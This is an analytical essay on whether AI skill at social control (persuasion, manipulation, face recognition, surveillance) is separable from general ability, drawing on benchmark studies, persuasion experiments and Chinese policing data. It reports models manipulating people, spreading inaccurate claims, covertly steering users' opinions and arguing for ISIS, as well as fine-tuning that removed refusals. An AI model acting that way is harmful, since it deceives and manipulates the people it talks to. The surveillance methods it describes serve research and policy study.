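Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Tests of skill at social control might work, because few companies have a commercial reason to train a model to find the organiser of a protest, though most of the steps in that job are ordinary.

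### What release date and shared data add

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone makes test scores correlate. If two tests are related only because scores on both rise over time, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with release date. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance on a test of school arithmetic (a correlation of about 0.69) and 72% on a test of graduate-level science (about 0.85). Release date alone would therefore make the two tests correlate at about 0.58.

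Krakauer removed the trend by subtracting from each score the value predicted by a straight line fitted over time. The first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks then fell from 90% to 77%, and the arithmetic and science tests still correlated at 0.47. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did something similar with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for model size rather than date, and the average correlation between 19 tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48.

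These corrections may remove too much. Newer and larger models are more able, and if a single ability explains why, correcting for release date removes part of what the analyst wanted to measure. Without the correction, though, the result depends heavily on which models are in the table. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

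Shared training data has a similar effect. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a larger collection contains more mathematics, more code and more argument. A model trained on a larger collection will improve at all three, even if what it learns about each doesn't help with the others.

Treating related models as independent also makes any result look more certain than it is. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and point out that many are altered copies of a few base models. They compared six possible structures and chose a general factor together with a separate factor for each benchmark. That seems a fair description of the evidence as a whole, because the general factor remains after every correction and the separate factors allow for skills that one test picks up and the others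 miss.

### Which control skills developers test

The usual benchmarks hardly measure skill at social control, so it is hard to say whether it can be separated from general ability. The closest test in these studies comes from Burnell and colleagues' set and asks a model to judge whether online comments are toxic. A censor's office does similar work, and Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of evaluation among the abilities that help with every exercise of power. The toxicity test had a loading of 0.83 on the reasoning factor, meaning that its scores rose and fell closely with that factor, much as scores on the mathematics tests did. This favours the general-skill view, but it is one test on 29 models, none newer than early 2023, and recognising a rude comment is easier than recognising a coded call to assemble.

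Tests of dangerous capabilities are the more obvious place to look. In 2023 *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Dafoe's co-author Toby Shevlane and other colleagues, urged developers to test for such capabilities before releasing a model. It listed persuasion, manipulation and political strategy among them. A year later Mary Phuong and colleagues tried out a set of tests on Google's Gemini models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The tests covered persuasion and deception but not surveillance or censorship.

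The leading companies then wrote frameworks that set out which capabilities they watch and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the categories to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

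Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even listed as a research category, meaning a risk that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That approach has some merit because the harm from a persuasive model depends a good deal on who uses it and how many people they reach. But rules on use don't measure how persuasive the next model is. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model might have reached its critical level for cybersecurity.

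Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind (2026) later described how it tests for this. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. They then measure attitudes again and observe what the participants do. The comparison group makes this test close to the measure of power that Dahl proposed.

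The tests cover both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory, and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, dates it to April 2026 and criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

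Neither company's framework has a category for surveillance, preventing coordination or enforcement. Some of the cybersecurity tests overlap with surveillance, since breaking into a phone is one way to watch its owner. The US standards agency NIST has long measured the accuracy of face-matching programs, but those are narrow tools. Companies, government institutes or security services may test general models for the missing skills without publishing the results. The frameworks probably lack these categories because the companies were looking for new and severe harms, such as a model that helps to make a weapon, whereas a model that helps police read people's messages makes an existing practice more efficient.

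### The missing study

To test this directly, researchers could add control tasks to an ordinary set of benchmarks and check whether models of equal general ability differ on them. In the nearest precedent, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues computed a general capability score for each of several dozen models and correlated it with scores on safety tests. One of these tests measured knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. More capable models tended to have more of this knowledge, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88. Ordinary benchmarks are not much more strongly correlated with general ability, since Epoch found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the benchmarks that make it up.

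Knowledge of weapons is very different from skill at handling people, but Ren and colleagues' results are still relevant to how a study of control skill should be designed. Tests of a model's tendencies gave quite different results from tests of its knowledge. For example, more capable models in the sample were more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them. A study of control skill would therefore have to score refusals separately from failures.

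The control tasks could use invented people and posts, so that nobody would be put under real surveillance. A model might have to work out which anonymous accounts belong to one writer, pick out the posts that are planning a gathering, or decide whether a described act breaks a curfew. Each of the four parts of social control would need several tests, since a single test might measure only its own quirks. The researchers would calculate general ability, G, without using any control test, and then fit

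C = a + bG + u,

where C is the control score, a and b are constants, and u is whatever general ability fails to predict.

Whether scores can separate control skill from general ability depends on how much of u, the part of the control score C that the general score G does not predict, is real rather than noise. Suppose control scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). If C and G correlate at 0.9, u has a variance of 100 × (1 − 0.81) = 19. If repeated tests of one model vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, noise accounts for 16 of that 19. Real differences between equally able models would have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points, and scores would barely separate control skill from general ability. With a correlation of 0.7, u would have a variance of 51, and the real differences would have a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. A government could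 then gain something by choosing its model carefully, and a regulator would have reason to look at control scores as well as general ones.

The rest of the analysis can follow the template of Zhu's study, which used two tests to check whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything beyond general ability. The results were mixed. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found that the professional benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. But several factors together predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a single index did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. This advantage appeared with simple linear methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Results for control skill could easily be just as mixed, so a study that ran only one of the tests might mislead.

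Choosing models released within the same few months prevents release date from inflating the correlations, but it leaves fewer models, and they differ less in general ability. Even with a good sample, a high correlation would not show that control skill is inseparable from general ability in training, because the correlation could also be high if the link were only contingent. Only a training experiment could settle whether the two are separable, and persuasion is the natural skill to start with because researchers have measured it better than any other control skill.

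## Persuasion, the control skill measured best

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a training experiment on persuasion. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten messages with the model. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants would have been paid after two exchanges.

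The researchers defined a model's effect as the average rating after these conversations minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Dahl measured power as the same kind of difference, but in what people did rather than what they thought. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved ratings by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model moved them by about 10.5.

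### What size and training add

One aim was to find out whether larger models are more persuasive. The researchers measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to pre-train a model, and estimated how much persuasion rises when compute increases tenfold. The journal Science published these figures in December 2025.

| Models | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
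|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Larger models are more persuasive if their post-training is the same, but size predicts very little among the companies' finished products. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved ratings by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, which probably took several times as much compute. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two versions are probably equal in scale and differ only in post-training. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the newer version may have improved at many other things besides persuasion.

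Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. Retraining open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies, added 2.32 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's view. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

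In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method lifted a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from about 6 points to 9. This small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, getting the same 3 points from size alone would take

10^(3 / 1.83) ≈ 44

times as much compute. The uncertainty in the slope puts the figure anywhere between about 22 and 130. A rough check is available, because GPT-4o took an estimated 51 times as much compute as the small Llama model, and the reward model closed the gap between them.

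Persuasion is therefore partly separable in training. Choosing among a model's replies doesn't change the model, so Llama became a better persuader without becoming better at mathematics. But the reward model was a retrained GPT-4o, so the system contained a far more capable model than the one writing the replies. A developer with only small models might gain less. The method also added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their twelve drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. About two-thirds of the small model's final 9 points were there before anyone trained it to persuade.

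Personal information about the participants added little. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. This raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. For persuasion, a controller's data seem to matter less than its model, contrary to the resources view. But a security service's file holds much more than a few survey answers, and could reveal what a person fears as well as how she votes.

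### Facts, persuasion and teaching

Much of the models' persuasiveness seems to come from a general skill, producing relevant information. The researchers randomly assigned models different strategies, including storytelling, moral appeals, and facts and evidence. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. Models also recall and arrange facts when they write a briefing or explain photosynthesis, so this is good evidence for the general-skill view.

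However, the number of claims explains only a small part of the gain from the reward model. The reward model increased the open models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply exactly here, but most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims, such as which claims the reward model favoured or how the replies presented them. That remaining gain is the best candidate for a separate skill at persuasion.

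Newer models can out-persuade professional persuaders and competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had studied and practised against them. Most of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from speed and volume, which help with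 nearly any writing task.

Relying on facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. In a study of 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven models were given the same instruction to rely on facts. It made the Claude models and Grok 4 more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points when told simply to persuade, but by only 11 when told to use facts. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged a concrete action were. This last finding is only a correlation, since a model may suggest an action because the person already seems convinced.

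Averaged over both instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models in the second experiment and Grok 4 the least. On the minimum wage, they moved 16.7% and 10.7% of people respectively, a gap well beyond the sampling error. Yet Grok 4 was capable in general, having scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a hard expert-level exam. This suggests that persuasion scores can be separated from scores for general ability, though the persuasion ranking depends on the instruction. GPT-5 came first of the four with the plain instruction and last with the instruction to use facts. With each model's better instruction, GPT-5 and Claude are level and Grok 4 is still last. Comparing control skills between models would therefore require trying several instructions on each.

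Controllers care more about what people do than what they think, and facts may be less useful for changing what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to people about real petitions, which participants could then sign with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, so Dahl's M was about 0.2. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

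The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the effects may be more closely related than this estimate suggests. The conversations persuaded mainly people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. Opponents of a government can use the same skill to mobilise their own side; one of the petitions, for example, opposed facial recognition.

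Teaching and persuading tend to rise and fall together, which is a problem for a developer who wants to remove skill at persuasion. In the petition experiments, participants' opinions moved more in the conditions where they said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87). In the contest with the debaters, holding the models to human length and speed cut their persuasive effect by 4.2 points and participants' ratings of how much they had learned by 11.8 points out of 100. Making answers shorter is a crude intervention, but it shows how a developer trying to make a model less persuasive could also make it worse at explaining.

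Persuasion should be easier to separate from inaccuracy. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. One possible explanation for the inaccuracy, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, is that a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of reliable ones. Imitating successful conversations didn't make models more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. A developer may therefore be able to make a persuasive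 model more honest without making it less persuasive.

Leaving out the reward model would avoid the persuasion it adds, but not the 6 points that the small Llama model started with. To find out whether those can also be removed, researchers could use the reward model to choose the least persuasive of the twelve replies, then test how much readers learned about the subject. If people learned just as much but changed their minds less, the skills would be more separable than the present evidence suggests.

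### Manipulation and the willingness to try

A developer might settle for removing only manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran Google DeepMind's manipulation test on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and gave another only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The comparison group read cards with one-sided information.

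On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's contained a manipulative tactic. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, and disparaging a group of people with more, though these correlations are exploratory. The extra manipulation helped in a few cases outside politics, such as reversing someone's preference between two invented food supplements. Mostly, though, the model persuaded well enough without it, so removing the manipulative tactics would leave a controller with most of its persuasive skill.

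The results also varied by topic. Gemini was most effective in an investment task and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A single persuasion score for a model may therefore leave out much of this variation, and a test on British voters is weak evidence of how the same model would do elsewhere.

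The Attempt to Persuade Eval, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model is willing to persuade, not how well it does so. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user simulated by a second model, and a third model judges whether its messages attempt to do so. Nobody has to be persuaded, so the researchers can include subjects that would be unethical to test on people. The 600 topics range from the merits of cake over pie to kidnapping for ransom.

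All the models would argue about harmless subjects, and many would also argue for terrible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk a user into joining the terrorist group ISIS. The ordinary GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm. After the researchers retrained it on harmful examples, it almost never refused. Such retraining probably teaches a model very little about persuasion, so the earlier refusals had masked an ability the model already had.

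Willingness can also change quickly from one release to the next. After FAR.AI told Google about its results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 became much less willing to argue for extreme causes. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that new GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on such topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude models were thus very skilled at political persuasion but very reluctant to use that skill for extreme ends.

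That reluctance would offer little protection against an ordinary government campaign. In the experiments on immigration and the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a model refused to take its assigned side. A request to persuade people that tomorrow's march is a bad idea is much more like an argument about the minimum wage than recruitment for ISIS. A model that refused such requests would probably also refuse a good deal of normal political writing.

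### From a survey to a population

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters about a month to get used to it, and then had it covertly argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The chatbot was meant to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

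After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about basic income moved opinions in a separate group by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. On an imagined ballot proposal, the two effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of meeting the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on people it reached was 0.068 standard deviations, which fits the overall result, since

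0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035.

Reaching every user would therefore have doubled the effect, but only to about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a discussion of the policy itself.

Users in the stealth group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company has to worry about that, whereas a government that allowed only one chatbot could have it argue openly and more often. But the government would still need people to raise political subjects or at least read the replies. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a model with persuasion training might do better. Even so, the chance to hold a real conversation seems scarcer than the skill to persuade someone in one, which favours the resources view.

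The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's views again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. When they followed up on the contest with the debaters after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If people kept only 40% of their shift in opinion from each month to the next, about 1% of it would remain after five months, but about 15% remained in the longer follow-up. The two studies used different models and people, but most of the shift probably fades early and a small part lasts. An effect that lasts a day is enough for a controller who wants to keep people away from a march tomorrow. Keeping a population loyal for years would require repeated conversations with the same people, and researchers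 don't yet know whether the effects of those conversations add up.

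## Face recognition in China: a narrow tool and its wider effects

Skill at persuasion is hard to separate from skill at explaining, but face recognition is much easier to separate from other abilities, because programs that can only recognize faces do it better than general models. China's police forces have bought such programs for years, and economists can use public records of the contracts to study how the programs affect protest and the companies that make them.

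### How a recogniser works

A face recogniser is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding. The program scales every list to the same length, so that each face becomes a point on a sphere. It then compares two faces by the cosine of the angle between their points, which is also how Drexler's network matches tasks to services. A value near 1 suggests that both photographs show the same person. To check a passport, the program compares two photographs. To name a stranger, it compares one photograph with a gallery of known faces and ranks the closest matches. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) applies the same method to recordings of people's heartbeats, so it isn't specific to faces.

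*ArcFace* (2018) introduced one way to train such a network. During training, the network has an extra layer that holds a reference point for each person in the training photographs, and it must pick the right person for each photograph. The obvious score for the right person would be s cos θ, where θ is the angle between the photograph's point and that person's reference point, and s is a constant. ArcFace uses

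s cos(θ + m)

instead, where m is a fixed margin that makes the right answer score worse than it otherwise would. If θ is 40° and m is 30°, the cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.34, and training can recover the loss only by moving the photograph to within 10° of the reference point. Over many photographs, this packs each person's pictures together and pushes different people apart. The developer then discards the extra layer, and the finished network can compare people who were not in the training photographs.

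Such a network can do nothing else because it outputs only a position on the sphere, not words or plans. Training rewards it for ignoring whatever differs between two photographs of the same person, such as expression and background.

Someone must also decide how close a match has to be. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. If the program wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million (an invented rate), each search would return about 30 wrong people. A stricter threshold would return fewer but miss the right person more often. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers face this choice with every predictive system, between false alarms that cause a backlash and threats they fail to see.

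General models have been poor at matching faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 open models whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. A specialised recogniser averaged 97.3% across six sets of photographs, while the best general model averaged 81.1% and nine scored within half a point of the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs taken 30 years apart, the recogniser scored 98.3% and no general model scored above 68.5%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion.

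The test may understate what some of these models can do. One of them scored exactly 50% on all six sets, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every pair. The test also excluded commercial models because of their licence terms. But *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) included OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4, and specialised recognisers still beat the general models on every set of faces.

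General models' weakness at recognising faces is not a dependable safeguard, however, because further training can remove it. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes general vision models that were poor at recognising faces and people until researchers trained them on those tasks. Some then came close to a specialised recogniser on an easy set of faces, and one kept its high score at classifying objects. Object classification is only a small part of general ability, but the result suggests that skill at recognising faces can be trained separately. A user can also connect a general model to a specialised recogniser without retraining either.

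### What the police buy, and whether it works

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether face recognition helps China's government suppress unrest. They took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, and with the software that 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms had registered with a ministry. Most of the analysis compares prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, from one quarter to the next.

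Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), the number of face recognition contracts in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (about 0.7 of a contract). Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to events rather than preparing for them. They also bought more high-resolution cameras and later hired fewer officers.

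Finding out whether the technology works is harder. Police buy it where they have had unrest and expect more, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this, because it makes unrest more or less likely but has nothing to do with police purchases. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Suppose people in two cities are angry about the same thing, but a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in one. The storm didn't depend on either police force's budget, so comparing what happens next in the two cities is closer to an experiment.

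Beraja and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements, combinations of them, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder combined with unrest elsewhere was the most important predictor, while weather by itself predicted little. When they used only the unrest that the selected predictors predicted, the estimated effect of unrest on police purchases rose from about 0.2 standard deviations to between 0.35 and 0.38.

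They then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already held more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a + b₁S + b₂W + b₃(W × S),

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and S is the stock of face-recognition contracts that the local police had signed by the previous quarter, both in standard deviations from the average. The effect of W is therefore b₂ + b₃S. In their basic version b₂ was 0.92 and b₃ was −0.23, so the effect of favourable weather was 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69 in one with a stock one standard deviation higher, a reduction of a quarter.

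The one-quarter reduction is a rough estimate. With all the controls included, the standard error implies a range of about 2% to 54%. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, but where police had bought many cameras and a lot of face recognition, the reduction was more than half. This fits the idea that data and skill make each other more useful, since footage of a crowd is of limited use until someone can identify the people in it.

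Beraja and colleagues tested whether prefectures that buy new technology are calmer simply because they are richer or better run. They ran a placebo test using AI that other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had bought from the same kind of firm, since those purchases should not affect unrest. The estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of the police's technology and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest made no difference either, and allowing for police hiring barely changed the result.

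This is good evidence that something about the police's purchases mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of face recognition. A police force that buys face recognition after a protest may also track phones or pay informers, and the effects of those measures would appear in the analysis as effects of face recognition. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* reports that the researchers acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

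Mellon criticized the weather method in *Rain, rain, go away*, a review of 289 studies, arguing that weather affects so many things that it rarely influences an outcome by only one route. According to a summary by PoliSciData, plausible side effects are often large enough to overturn published results. Mellon's criticism is general, but it could apply here. For example, storms also change how many officers are on the streets. If prefectures with more police technology also have more people working indoors, weather might matter less there for reasons unrelated to the police. The placebo test makes that explanation less likely, because such places should also buy more AI for their hospitals and schools.

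Counting unrest from news reports adds another uncertainty. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. Police who become better at controlling a city might also become better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues respond that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Their counts also resembled those from other sources, including Radio Free Asia.

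Even at face value, a reduction of a quarter leaves plenty of unrest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points to the "white paper" protests of 2022, when people across China criticised the central leadership despite extensive surveillance. Beraja and colleagues studied an earlier period, and they do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Still, if their estimate is even roughly right, a program with no general ability can help to prevent collective action. That makes it a much more serious example of control without generality than a speed camera.

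### What police contracts do for the firms

Beraja and colleagues also looked at how government contracts affected the companies. They called a contract politically motivated if a police or security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five were for commercial customers, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear customer.

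The firms might have grown after any government contract, so the researchers compared them with firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest. The firms with police contracts still produced about 10 more products. Adjusting for firm and contract size reduced the gap to four, which could have been chance. However, a gap of about four was statistically significant when the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. Police contracts in quieter places also raised commercial output, though perhaps slightly less, so the benefit seems to come from working for the police rather than from the protest that prompted the contract.

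Firms with politically motivated contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting, but this result is less certain. At most 1,095 firms had such contracts, and only about 1% of those firms exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the finding depends on about eleven companies or fewer.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern. The counts come largely from company announcements, so they probably miss deals that the buyer or seller wanted to keep secret.

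### Shared data

Police footage may explain why work for the police leads to products for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, describe a firm that gets access to video from street cameras when it supplies a police department. The firm trains a program to follow one face from camera to camera, then adapts the program for shops that want to follow customers around and predict what they will buy. In a simplified form of their model, a firm's commercial and government output are

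q_c = F_c(d, s, n_c) and q_g = F_g(d, s, n_g),

where d is data, s is other inputs that both kinds of work can use, such as software for managing large data sets, and n_c and n_g are the staff and equipment assigned to each. An engineer's hour can go to only one of the two. Data can go to both, and so can an algorithm trained on it, which matters if the law forbids the firm to reuse the footage itself.

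Working for the police could help a firm's commercial business by supplying data, or hurt it by taking up its engineers' time. To separate these effects, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared firms with police contracts in prefectures that had many high-resolution cameras per person to firms with police contracts in prefectures that had few. Over three years, firms in the first group produced about 1.9 more commercial products (an increase of 20.2%) and 2.9 more government products (51.9%) than firms in the second. Firms in the first group were older and better funded, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result held when the researchers excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they controlled for the value of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture.

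The researchers could not observe the footage that a firm received, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. The split between commercial and government products is also imprecise, because the program that sorted them by customer was right only about 72% of the time. But people in the industry give a similar account. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

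Face recognition also avoids a problem that affects AI trained on what people write. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that repression makes people hide their views, which leaves less useful information to train on. People who hide their views still show their faces in the street, unless they wear masks, so a government that watches more closely will usually get more data for its face recognition systems.

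The recogniser can therefore run without general ability, but the data, engineers and companies behind it also serve other purposes. A large commercial face-recognition industry will almost certainly be of some use to the police. A program that spots returning customers in a shop needs only a different set of reference photos to spot people who have been at a protest.

This partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that the abilities useful for exercising power come from mainstream AI research. But the evidence links police work to more commercial software for uses such as shops and traffic cameras, not to more general AI that can write software or plan a project. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions. They studied only face-recognition firms, so they cannot tell whether police demand drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. The contracts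 also date from the 2010s, when a police force that wanted AI to read messages as well as match faces usually had to buy a separate program for each job.

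## Surveillance carried out with general-purpose models

A police force can now use one general model to read messages, translate them and write reports. The companies that sell such models have the best evidence of how security services use them, because they can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found and stopped between January and July 2026. The people running these operations used Claude, which Anthropic did not build for surveillance and whose terms of use forbid it.

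### What the users took from the model

The operation with the widest reach was in Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the programming for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform collects calls and texts, recognises speakers who change SIM cards and looks for signs of secret meetings. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model on the agency's own computers produces a dossier on it. Claude provided programming skill, which a telephone company could also use to build a billing system. The state had to supply the rest, including access to the networks and to the national biometric register.

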